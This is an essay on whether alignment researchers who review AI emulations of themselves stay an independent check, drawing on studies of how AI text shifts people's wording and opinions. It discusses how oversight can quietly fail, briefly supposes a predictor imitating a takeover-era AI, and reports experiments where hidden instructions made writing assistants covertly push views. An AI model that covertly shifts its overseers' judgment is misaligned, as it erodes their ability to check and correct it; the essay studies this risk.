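# Whether researchers who review AI emulations of themselves stay an independent check

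## Why would anyone check an AI emulation against the living researcher?

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that reliably do what people want. Few people do it, and the systems they worry about are improving quickly. One way to speed up the work is to have AI do it, for example by imitating the people who already do it well. Developers would pick a researcher, build a system that produces the work she would produce, and run many copies of it at high speed. The researcher would stay on to judge whether the system's work is what she would have written.

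The *original* is the living researcher, and the *emulation* is the AI system that developers build to produce her work. To judge the emulation, the original has to read a great deal of what it produces, and people pick up habits from what they read. If she slowly comes to write and think like the emulation, her approval is no longer good evidence that it resembles the person the developers set out to copy.

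### The appeal of copying a person

On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, johnswentworth ranks simulating alignment researchers as easily the best of the "dumb" alignment ideas. The simulation should do no worse than the researchers themselves, and it may do better because it can run faster than real time. Imitation is also a simple training target, and a system that meets it is about as well aligned as the people it copies. Speed matters because, as Joe Carlsmith argues in an essay on automating alignment research, humans will probably run out of time if AI labour speeds up the building of more capable AI while safety work still depends on slow and scarce humans.

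Nobody can copy a researcher by scanning her brain and running the result on a computer. Developers can train a language model to predict what she would write, but johnswentworth argues that this is radically different. Suppose someone prompts a model for a johnswentworth post from the year 2050, hoping to get ideas that nobody has had yet. The model has to extrapolate far beyond the writing it learned from. If it does this badly, the post will be useless, but if it does it very well, it may predict that a superhuman AI will have taken over by 2050 and return what that AI would write under johnswentworth's name.

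The post argues that if humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI on its present course is *p*, humanity needs log₂(1/*p*) bits of improvement, which is five bits for a chance of 1 in 32 and about twenty for one in a million. It argues that imitation can safely supply only a few bits, so imitation helps mainly when the field is already close to a solution. As a partial remedy, a commenter suggested having the AI query the real researcher now and then to check that its predictions were still on track.

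A cheaper plan is to collect everything a researcher has written, fine-tune the best available language model on it (train the model further on those texts), and repeat this whenever a better model comes out. Colleagues could consult the resulting partial replica at any hour, for instance to ask what is wrong with a new safety proposal. Sceptics replied in 2025 that a model tuned to sound like someone still makes things up, gets distracted and fails to learn from experience, so the replica would be bad at research in the same ways as language models generally were.

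Part of that reply is out of date. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported on automated alignment researchers in *Automated Alignment Researchers* and in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Both describe general agents running on its Claude models, not imitations of named people. But the agents Chen and colleagues built work on a research problem for up to 48 hours, keep a file of what they have tried, and found better methods than 28 experienced researchers proposed (the humans had no chance to refine their proposals). Stamina is therefore less of an obstacle to an emulation than it was, though resembling a particular person is a separate problem.

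*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 essay, makes the most ambitious case. It starts from the claims that a faster copy of a person would probably care about that person, and that there is no other convincing example of a smarter agent aligned to a weaker one. Without brain scanners, a program would have to learn gradually to act as the person would, using her behaviour and perhaps recordings of her brain activity.

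The essay's main concern is that a learned imitation might not keep behaving like the researcher in situations outside its training. Predicting what a person will do can be harder than being that person, so training might produce a predictor that is smarter than she is and only imitates her. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, think that the arguments for an extinction risk from such training are flawed. The essay, by contrast, holds that imitation with very large neural networks is not safe by default. Its second concern, which matters more here, is that an emulation that developers make once and then leave alone would tend to become less like the researcher, and would have to keep studying her just to keep understanding her goals.

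### Why ask the original?

Even if general agents can already beat experienced researchers at some alignment problems, there is still a reason to copy a particular researcher, because those agents worked on problems with a clear test and much alignment research has none. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and flattery of the user, so that a test rather than a fallible human decides whether a fix works. Carlsmith calls the research without such a test conceptual research, and observes that the main way to evaluate it is for humans to think about it. Humans also disagree about which of the existing work is good.

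Carlsmith separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. People usually have some evidence about a human colleague's process, because they know that she is mostly trying to get the answer right. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI, and an emulation is, in effect, an attempt to recover it. A reader who cannot tell whether an emulation's argument is sound still has some reason to trust it if a careful researcher would have made the same argument. That depends on how closely the emulation resembles the researcher, so somebody has to measure the resemblance.

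*MirrorMind* (2025) models individual scientists from their publications. One way to test such a model is to ask it questions the publications settle, but nobody needs an emulation to answer questions the scientist has already answered in print.

People who know her work well could also check the emulation, but the nearest precedent suggests that they are not very good at it. According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and Matthew Crosby put ten questions to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and to GPT-3, an early large language model that they had trained further on Dennett's writing. They collected four machine answers to each question, without selecting the best, and asked people to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) records that 25 experts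 on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the experimenters had expected 80%. Dennett could say more than the experts, and told Vice that most of the machine answers were pretty good, that a few were nonsense or missed his views entirely, and that he would sign on to a few of the best.

Only the living researcher can say what she thinks about a question nobody has asked her before. *Guardian Angels*, a mid-2026 proposal for AI systems that each emulate a single user, relies entirely on this. It treats the user as an oracle whom the system asks whenever it is unsure. The system then trains on her answer so that it need never repeat the mistake. On this view, drift in the system's values only has to stay slow enough not to matter within one human lifetime, so it needs no general solution. The remedy for any remaining doubt is to ask the user more questions.

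In these proposals, the emulation drifts and the living researcher corrects it. Commenters on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* point out that people's values change over the years, and that it is hard to keep a model in step with a living person whose state of mind nobody can observe directly. But they mean changes the person would have gone through anyway. The possibility that the emulation changes the researcher gets much less attention.

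### One round of review

Marit, an invented researcher, has an emulation trained on her papers, her emails and her comments on other people's drafts. One *round* of review might go like this.

1. Marit gets a question that she has never written about. Suppose a company trains a model to pass a lie detector: does the model become honest, or does it learn the lies that the detector misses? She writes a page in reply, with no AI output in view.
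2. The emulation produces three replies of its own to the same question. It has no access to hers.
3. A colleague strips the names and formatting from all four pages, shuffles them, and gives them to Marit a few weeks later. This is *blind review*: nobody tells the original which pieces are hers and which are the emulation's.
4. Marit marks each page for whether she would have written it and whether she would put her name to it. Where a page is nearly right, she rewrites it until it is.
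5. Engineers retrain the emulation on her marks and her rewrites. The next round starts with a new question.

The blinding is weaker than it sounds, because Marit may well recognise an argument she made herself. The delay helps a little. The blinding does stop her from marking a page down merely because a machine produced it.

The Dennett experiment covers roughly the first half of this. Dennett answered before the machine did, so its answers could not have influenced his. Other people then judged the unlabelled answers. The experiment had no second round and did not use Dennett's opinion of the answers to train the model.

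*Exposure* covers reading, rating and rewriting the emulation's work. When Marit *reads* a page, its phrases and line of argument enter her memory. When she *rates* it, she has to judge whether she could have said each paragraph, which means trying out the thought as her own. *Rewriting* involves her even more, because she starts from the emulation's order of points and its omissions, changes what sounds wrong to her and keeps the rest. The finished page then counts as hers in the training data and, quite possibly, in her own mind.

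A researcher could end up reading a lot of her emulation's writing. Marit gets three machine replies to every question, so she reads three pages by the emulation for each page she writes for the exercise. *Guardian Angels* aims to keep the load on its user light, with many questions early on and only a few hard ones per day after that. Three a day is still more than a thousand a year, and by design they are the questions where the user's own answer was hardest to predict.

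### How the check could fail

Marit's *baseline* is how she wrote, thought and judged before any exposure to the emulation. *Absorption* is a lasting shift, caused by exposure, in her own wording, views or judgment toward the emulation's. Suppose the emulation opens every problem by separating what a model is able to do from what it has an incentive to do, a habit Marit lacks. In the first round she marks this as unlike her. By the sixth she has read it in more than a dozen replies, left it in several rewrites, and begun to open her own pages the same way. She now marks it as exactly what she would have written, which is accurate for how she writes today.

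Everything in this story could happen without carelessness or bad faith, and without the emulation trying to persuade anyone. *Guardian Angels* sensibly says that such a system should not be designed to manipulate or guide its user, but Marit's emulation would satisfy that rule. Her verdicts are sincere and her blinding is intact. Yet the gap between her answers and the emulation's shrinks each round, and the engineers cannot tell from the gap alone which of the two has changed.

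If a researcher picks up a habit of presentation from her emulation, that is fairly harmless, but picking up a mistake is worse. Suppose Marit's emulation regularly underrates one way a safety test can fail, and after enough rounds of review she underrates it too. She then certifies the error she should have caught, and the developers run a thousand copies of the emulation because she approved it. The risk is greatest on new questions, which the emulation is meant to work on, because she has no settled view of them to defend.

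The case for imitation rests on the promise that the copy would do no worse than the researchers would have done without it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) formalize a comparison of this kind in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They consider an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and queries a human demonstrator less and less often. If an event would have been unlikely had the demonstrator acted the whole time, with no involvement from the imitator, they prove an upper limit on how likely it is when the imitator acts instead.

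An *independent reference* is a standard of comparison that the thing being tested has not influenced. Marit was one at her baseline. After a year of rounds she may not be, just as a plank cut to match a ruler can't be used to check that ruler.

Marit may also be fine. She is an expert who reads to find fault, and a year of spotting errors in an imitation of herself could sharpen her sense of what she thinks. Reasoning alone can't settle which of these happens, and no published study appears to have tested it directly. A direct test would retrain an emulation on a researcher's own verdicts over several rounds and measure the researcher before and after. Hobbyists do build language-model copies of themselves and correct them repeatedly, but they score the copy rather than themselves.

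The evidence therefore has to come from neighbouring cases, such as people who write with AI assistants, talk to chatbots or take advice from a biased system. It has to support three claims, and the worry collapses if any one of them is false:

- **Exposure changes people.** Reading, rating or rewriting AI output has to shift how they write, what they believe or how they judge.
- **The change lasts.** An echo that fades within the hour would be gone before Marit sat down to the next round.
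- **The change distorts the check.** Her shift has to run toward the emulation, and it has to reach the answers and verdicts that the developers use to score it. If Marit merely picked up a few phrases and went on rejecting the same bad arguments as before, she would still be doing her job.

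## Do people keep an AI's wording and style once it is out of view?

The first two claims are easiest to test on wording, because researchers can count words. But the results are easy to misread. A page may sound like an AI because an AI wrote part of it, even if the person who signed it hasn't changed how she writes. Evidence that she has absorbed the AI's style has to come from work she wrote without AI help.

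### Changed texts and changed writers

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) shows that relying heavily on a chatbot can change what people write, but it gives no evidence that the writers themselves change. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) In the study, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness; 45 worked without AI, and 55 could use a chatbot however they liked. About half of the 55 let the chatbot write much of the essay, and these heavy users were 69% more likely than the people without AI to write an essay that took no side. They also reported that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else. People who used the chatbot lightly, such as for information or advice, wrote much like those who had none.

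The 69% may be an overestimate of the chatbot's effect. Access to the chatbot was assigned at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it, and those with no strong opinion about money may have been the most willing to let it write the essay.

The same researchers ran a comparison that avoids this problem. They took 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each came with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to three language models and compared the results with the students' revisions. The students had made small changes in many different directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had argued that America was not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh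 the persistent cons". A model asked to fix the grammar changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which means the opposite. The students never saw the models' revisions, so the revisions could not have influenced them.

Much of the research on AI and style examines text written or rewritten with AI. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) found in experiments that AI rewriting removed many of the signals that software uses to tell one author's messages from another's. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) found, also in experiments, that people who wrote with an AI suggestion in view ended up close to its wording and structure, even where they had not copied it. The effect was strongest when the suggestion was a finished answer and weaker when it was an outline.

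A much larger study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covered more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, academic papers and political speeches. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), language models are making writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. (The self-driving essays suggest that meaning does change, though an average over so many texts could hide many sentences whose meaning was reversed.) Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) adds that variety dropped sharply when ChatGPT arrived, and that heavier use afterwards was associated with further loss. But published texts can't show whether people learned to write differently or just pasted in more AI text.

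Marit writes a page unaided in each round, so nothing in it can have been pasted. If the emulation's phrases appear there, she wrote them herself.

### A picture game with a chatbot

People also can't paste AI text into unscripted speech, so Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) used it to look for changes in the speakers themselves in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. Their July 2026 revision reports an experiment on individuals and a large analysis of podcasts. They preregistered the experiment, putting their plan on record in advance.

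The 496 participants played a picture game with a chatbot. In each of 12 turns, a player saw six pictures, read the chatbot's description of one of them and guessed which it was. The player then learned the right answer and described that picture aloud. The experimenters had secretly told the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs of near-synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "fix" and "repair". Each chosen word came up four times. With some players, picked at random, the chatbot used the other word from each pair, so a general preference for "mug" can't explain the results.

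During the game, players used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. (Sometimes they used both or neither.) They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles. Next, without the chatbot, they described new pictures for a future human player. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The gap between the two had shrunk only from 44 percentage points to about 36.

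The experimenters then asked players whether they had noticed anything about the chatbot's language, and only 15 of the 496 (3%) had spotted the pattern. Finally, players saw a picture with both words beside it and picked the word they preferred. They picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. The influence was weaker than when players produced words freely, perhaps because people who see both options stop to think, or because the question about the chatbot's language had made some of them wary.

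This is good evidence that exposure changes people's unaided language, and that they rarely notice. Yakura and colleagues explain it by *entrenchment*, meaning that a word becomes easier to recall each time a person encounters or uses it. The experiment can't separate the effects of encountering and using a word, because players both read the words and said them aloud during the game. Marit also both encounters and uses words when she rewrites a page.

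The experiment is much weaker evidence that the change lasts. The gap was three minutes, and Yakura and colleagues describe the result as only an early signal. The game also made copying unusually easy and sensible. People have no considered preference between "mug" and "cup", and a player who has just seen "mug" lead to the right picture has some reason to use it with the next player. Marit may have reasons for preferring "deceptive" to "dishonest" when she describes a model, which could make her wording harder to change. But she might also read her emulation's favourite expressions hundreds of times a year, while the players met each word in only four turns.

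### The rise and fall of "delve"

The podcast analysis covers years instead of minutes. It relies on the fact that early versions of ChatGPT used certain words far more than people do. To identify those words, Yakura and colleagues took scientific abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT, had several GPT models polish them, and compared the results with the originals. If *p* is the share of documents that contain a word, the word's score is

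ln[*p*(GPT) / (1 − *p*(GPT))] − ln[*p*(human) / (1 − *p*(human))].

A score of zero means the models neither add nor remove the word. "Delve" scored highest, at above 4, which means polishing multiplied the odds of finding it in an abstract by more than 50.

The researchers then transcribed podcasts and kept the episodes in which people seemed to be speaking spontaneously. They identified these episodes with a classifier trained on human ratings, which was about 90% accurate. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of conversation.

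Words go in and out of fashion for all sorts of reasons, so a rise in "delve" after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, would prove little by itself. The researchers needed an estimate of how common the word would have been had there been no ChatGPT. They used the *synthetic control* method, which builds that estimate out of other words:

1. For each month, count the share of episodes that contain "delve".
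2. Collect possible "donor" words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. Leave out the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because if speakers start saying "delve" where they used to say "explore", ChatGPT has affected "explore" too.
3. Keep the 100 donors whose use moved most like that of "delve" in the six years before the release.
4. Find the weighted average of those donors that best reproduces the history of "delve" over the same six years.
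5. Continue that average past the release date, and compare it with what people actually said.

Let *y*(*t*) be the logarithm of the share of episodes containing "delve" in month *t*, and *x*(*j*, *t*) the same for donor *j*. The method uses non-negative weights *w*(*j*) that add up to 1 and minimise the sum of [*y*(*t*) − Σ *w*(*j*) *x*(*j*, *t*)]² over the months before the release. After the release, the weighted sum Σ *w*(*j*) *x*(*j*, *t*) is the counterfactual. If it corresponds to 1% of episodes containing "delve" and the real figure is 1.44%, the word is 44% above its counterfactual.

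In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was used about 44% more than its counterfactual between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The researchers also ran the same procedure on each of the 100 donor words, as if it were a word ChatGPT uses unusually often. None departed from its counterfactual as much as "delve" did.

The rise did not last:

| Podcasts | "Delve" against its counterfactual, months 13–18 after release | Same, last six months recorded (to April 2026) |
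|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample across all categories | +9% | −35% |

The gap peaked around the middle of 2024. By then people were talking about "delve" as a sign of AI writing, so anyone who didn't want to sound like a chatbot had a reason to avoid it. OpenAI's models were also using it less. Polishing an abstract with GPT-3.5-turbo multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380, compared with about 40 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 uses the word slightly less than people do.

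Less exposure could explain a return to normal, but it doesn't as easily explain why use of the word fell below normal. A better explanation is that speakers deliberately avoided it. They might instead have been copying GPT-5's tendency to avoid the word, but that seems unlikely because Yakura and colleagues found no general decline in the words that ChatGPT avoids.

"Delve" is also the most famous of these words, and the use of others changed differently. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in speech after its release, 13 of them clearly, and eight became less common, two of them clearly. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have remained more common. GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the old signature words, so speakers may still be using some that the newest models no longer favour. That would be evidence that people keep an AI's wording, although they also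 still read text from older models and pick up words from each other.

Marit could presumably drop a habit in the same way once somebody pointed it out. With "delve", that took millions of users and a good deal of press coverage. Hardly anyone reads her emulation closely enough to notice its habits, and those who do may assume that the habits are hers. (Some groups of writers resist AI style more than others, so her attitude to the emulation would matter as well.)

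Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, reached a similar result with a much smaller collection of 22 million words from 17 conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology. They took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast from before and after 2022. Twenty words that earlier research had linked to AI became roughly 23% more common on a weighted average, while 87 synonyms of such words stayed about level. Fourteen of the 20 words rose, five of them significantly, but "realm" and "crucial" fell significantly. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to the figure that Yakura and colleagues found, but the word is so rare that the collection was too small to rule out chance.

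Anderson and colleagues rightly leave open whether AI caused the shift. They made a simple before-and-after comparison, and their choice of podcasts may explain part of the shift. "Align" was one of the words that rose significantly, and several of the shows discuss AI, where the alignment of AI systems became a much bigger topic after 2022. They also matched the number of episodes in the two periods but not the number of words. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about a fifth of the earlier words and nearly a third of the later ones. Yakura and colleagues test for cause more carefully. They repeated their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, and found no comparable rise in the words typical of ChatGPT after any of those dates.

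Neither study shows a large change in how people talk. In the podcasts that Anderson and colleagues collected, "delve" rose from about 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words. A million words is roughly a hundred hours of conversation, so a listener would hear one or two extra "delves" in that time. The studies also don't follow individual speakers. A guest who says "meticulous" may never have used ChatGPT and may have picked up the word from a colleague who had.

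The podcasts are closer to Marit's situation than the picture game is in one respect, because many of the speakers presumably kept reading AI text, just as she keeps reviewing. The podcast data therefore can't show what happens when exposure stops, but Marit's exposure continues. A shift in her wording only has to last until the next round, when reading more of the emulation's pages renews it.

### A month after the chatbot

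How far apart rounds would need to be depends on how long a shift lasts without renewed exposure. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, preprint, January 2024) followed 61 students for about 30 days. They first came to a lab on seven consecutive days. Each day they had three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a brick, and then had to come up with new features for a product. Of the students, 31 used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6 and 30 worked alone. Nobody had ChatGPT on days 1 and 7, or around day 30, when the students listed uses for a sponge.

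Raters scored the answers without knowing which group each student was in. Students had more novel and more useful ideas with ChatGPT, but most of that advantage was gone by day 7. The similarity between their answers lasted longer. Liu and colleagues measured it with a language model that turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compared each student's answers with those of others in the same group, on a scale where 1 means identical.

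On the first day, before one group got ChatGPT, the similarity scores for the lists of uses were 0.35 in that group and 0.36 in the other. While the first group had ChatGPT, its daily averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.59, compared with 0.30 to 0.48 for the students working alone. After ChatGPT was removed, the former users scored 0.36 on day 7 and 0.39 on day 30, while the others scored 0.33 on both days. A simpler count of shared strings of characters was also higher for the former ChatGPT users on day 30, at 2.34 compared with 1.45.

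If this result holds up, five days with a chatbot affected students' unaided work for weeks afterward, as the second claim requires. Liu and colleagues report that the day-30 difference in similarity is significant at *p* ≤ .001, but they do not explain whether their test treated the similarity scores as independent, which they are not. If each of 31 students contributes one text, there are 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 pairs, and every student belongs to 30 of them, so one student who writes a very ordinary list raises 30 scores at once.

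Treating the scores as independent understates the standard error of the average score by a factor of √(1 + 2(*n* − 2)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of students in the group and *ρ* is the correlation between two scores that have a student in common. With *n* = 31 and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, that factor is about 2.6. A result that appeared to have *p* = .001 would really have *p* of about .2, which is almost no evidence. The true *ρ* in this experiment could be higher or lower. A sounder method would be to shuffle the students between the two groups many times and see how often chance alone produces a gap of 0.06.

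Other numbers in the preprint give mixed support. Liu and colleagues plotted the lists of uses as points on a map and measured how widely each group's points spread. On day 30 the former ChatGPT users covered a smaller area than the others (0.15 against 0.23), but on day 7 the two areas were the same (0.22). It would be strange for an effect to be missing one day after exposure and present three weeks later. Perhaps the students who had got used to ChatGPT kept using it at home, and the day-30 result reflects that later use. The result could also be noise, since there were only 61 people with a single list each. The preprint's statistics also contain at least one discrepancy, because it gives average novelty scores on day 30 of 2.40 and 2.56 but reports a significance test for a difference of 3.69.

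Applying the result to Marit raises a further problem. Liu and colleagues conclude that the students kept producing AI-like responses, but the similarity scores compare students with one another, not with ChatGPT. Five days with the same tool might have taught the students to lay out lists the same way, which would make their lists similar even if they didn't resemble ChatGPT's. For the review loop, it matters whether Marit's unaided pages become more like the emulation's. A repeat of the experiment could measure similarity to ChatGPT directly by scoring each student's unaided answers against a fresh set of ChatGPT answers to the same question.

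The only evidence that a change in wording lasts for weeks after exposure ends is one small preprint with an unclear test. There is good evidence that a change lasts for minutes, and fairly good evidence that it continues during ongoing exposure.

### Editing a draft until it sounds right

In each round Marit also rewrites pages that are nearly right. Baumler, Bao and colleagues studied how well people can do this in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026). Their 81 participants chose kinds of personal writing from a list that included wedding vows, apologies and condolence letters. Each person wrote two texts alone. For four more texts, they supplied the details, a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini) wrote a draft of about 150 words, and they edited it until it sounded like them.

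The participants made sensible and quite personal edits. Some removed dashes or changed "cozy" to "comfortable" and "assistance" to "help". One cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". To measure the effect, Baumler and colleagues used software trained to place texts by the same author close together even when their subjects differ. They report the results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

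Editing moved the drafts' style toward the person's unaided writing (*g* = 0.55) and away from the AI's (*g* = −0.41). But the edited drafts were still much closer to AI writing than to the person's unaided writing (*g* = −1.43). They were also closer to other people's edited drafts than to the editor's unaided writing. Much of what people left unchanged was AI style common to all the drafts.

The participants, however, rated their edited drafts as almost exactly as representative of their personal style as the texts they had written alone (*g* = 0.01). These ratings correlated only weakly with the software's measurements (0.24). After the study, 58 of the 81 participants said they would rather edit an AI draft than write alone the next time personal style mattered.

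This disagreement may be partly due to the software's limits. Its measurements relied on only two unaided texts per person, and these were different kinds of text from the edited ones. Someone might have written an apology alone and edited a eulogy, for example. Baumler and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the edited drafts look less like their editors' own writing than they were. People may also not care about some features the software measures. If a writer doesn't regard the rhythm of her sentences as part of her style, she isn't wrong to leave it alone. Still, the gap is large, and the participants had chosen tasks where it mattered to sound like themselves.

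Baumler and colleagues did not test whether editing changed how people wrote afterwards, so their study is not evidence of absorption. It still matters to the review loop because, if Marit edits as the participants did, each of her rewrites carries some of the emulation's style back into the training data under her name, even if her unaided writing never changes. Leaving that style in would also make the emulation look better than it is if the engineers scored it by how little she had to change.

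Unlike o4-mini, Marit's emulation would be trained on her writing. Its drafts would be closer to her style, so they would have less foreign style to leave in her writing. She might also accept more of their text. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) found in *Who Owns the Text?* that writers used about five percentage points more AI text when the suggestions drew on a sample of their earlier writing.

The engineers can learn something about Marit from the changes she makes to a draft, because she had to notice a difference and supply her own version. The sentences she leaves alone are harder to interpret. She may have agreed that she would have written them that way, or she may not have noticed the wording, just as 97% of the people who played the picture game did not notice the chatbot's choice of "mug".

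## Do people take on an AI's views and ideas, and do they notice?

Marit can still do her job if she starts to write "deceptive" where she used to write "dishonest". Starting to believe what the emulation argues would be a bigger problem. Researchers can test for this quite directly by deciding in advance what an AI will argue and then checking whether people's views move toward that position.

### An assistant that takes sides

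Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first experiment of this kind, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant built on GPT-3 that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media with one group and against it with the other.

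In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people whose assistant favoured social media called it good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. That is a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, and the assistant critical of social media moved people about as far the other way (0.19). The opinions in the posts shifted more than twice as far, by about 0.5 standard deviations. Presumably some people accepted sentences without adopting the opinions in them, so co-written posts make their writers' views seem to have changed more than they did.

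Jakesch and colleagues asked people at the end of the study what they had thought before it, because stating an opinion beforehand might have committed them to it. They had formed the groups at random, so the groups' earlier opinions should have been about the same. But the opinions people recalled differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on which assistant they had used. The difference is small and may be partly chance. Still, it suggests that some people who moved toward the AI's position came to think they had held it all along. If that happens to Marit, she can't recover her baseline from memory.

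Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with a larger study, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Its two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone. A second group saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the experimenters had told to favour testing, and could press the tab key to add them to the essay. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without the tool. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise the experiment's purpose.

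On a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), people who wrote with the AI's biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The average would shift by the same amount if nearly half of the people who saw the suggestions had moved a full point, for instance from "not sure" to one step short of "yes".

About 30% of the people with the tool accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. They weren't a random sample, since they chose to ignore the suggestions. They probably started out further from the AI's position than the average participant, because people who disagreed with the assistant in the earlier experiment accepted fewer suggestions. They still ended up closer to that position than people who had never seen a suggestion, which is probably stronger evidence of influence than the same result in a random sample. Marit may therefore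 be influenced by pages she rejects.

The second experiment recorded people's opinions weeks in advance to track how each person's views changed. Each of its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who saw such suggestions moved from their earlier opinions toward the AI's, while people who wrote alone did not move.

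### Noticing the slant

Little of this was obvious to the participants. About three quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced," according to Science News, and Dolan adds that most people completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

Jakesch and colleagues found that participants were less likely to notice the assistant's bias when it matched their own opinion. When the suggestions opposed their opinion, 30% noticed that they were unbalanced, compared with only 10% when the suggestions supported it. This is a problem for Marit because an emulation that works at all will agree with her most of the time, and its departures from her views will be scattered among pages of things she does believe.

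Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected a warning to help, as similar ones have against misinformation. In the second experiment, they warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Both groups' attitudes shifted as much as those of people who got no warning. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "their attitudes about the issues still shifted."

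Warnings have reduced AI's influence on people in other studies. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified items with the help of an AI that made systematic mistakes. People who had read a warning copied the AI's mistakes less. In the third experiment, the warning did not stop them from following bad advice while the AI was helping, but it made them less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later decided alone. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a survey experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with a version of ChatGPT that was trying to change their minds. ChatGPT persuaded people less when they had reason to think it was politically biased, such as having read that its training data leaned toward the party they opposed.

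A warning may work only if people can act on it. Someone sorting items into classes can look harder at the next item, because it has a right answer. A Republican who hears that a chatbot leans Democratic can discount what it says about taxes. But someone who is told that an assistant is biased about the death penalty, and then reads a suggestion that seems sensible, has no obvious way to know how much to discount it. Marit would usually be in that last position, because many of her questions have no answer key and the emulation isn't an opponent.

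### Reading arguments and writing with them

People who read a list of the AI's arguments for standardized testing, without the autocomplete, shifted their opinions less than people who wrote with it. If people had changed their minds only because they learned new arguments, the list should have worked about as well. Writing alongside the AI seems to influence people beyond the arguments themselves, which suggests that the riskiest parts of Marit's review are those where she writes with the AI.

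It is hard to say what explains the gap, because the list and the suggestions differed in several ways. People saw the list before they wrote, but the suggestions came while they were writing. Each suggestion continued the sentence the person had just begun, and a new one appeared at the next pause. Text at the cursor is also harder to ignore than a list, which a bored participant can skim.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to find the mechanism, and offered three candidates:

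- People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, because the mismatch is uncomfortable (*cognitive dissonance*).
- People may work out what they think by looking at what they wrote, much as they would work out someone else's opinion (*self-perception*).
- One side's arguments may simply come to mind more easily after the task (*biased scanning*).

The first two depend on what a person writes, but they could still explain the people who accepted no suggestions if the suggestions influenced what those people typed themselves.

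When Marit reads a page by the emulation, she is roughly like the people with the list. When she rewrites one, she is much more like the people with the autocomplete, because the emulation supplies text, she keeps some of it, and the page goes out under her name. Rating is somewhere in between, because she adds nothing to the page but has to decide whether each paragraph is something she would say. If the result applies to her too, rewriting should change her opinions the most.

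Marit finishes her own page before she sees the emulation's replies, whereas the autocomplete reached people who were still making up their minds. (Naaman also writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI, according to Science News.) Writing first protects Marit's answer to the current question, but it does less for her answer to the next one, which she writes after reading three more of the emulation's pages.

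### Agreeing is easier than thinking of something

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied what people do while writing with an opinionated AI assistant. Nineteen people wrote about social media with an assistant that was either for it or against it. Right afterwards, the researchers interviewed each person while replaying the session, pausing at moments such as the arrival of a suggestion to ask what the writer had been thinking.

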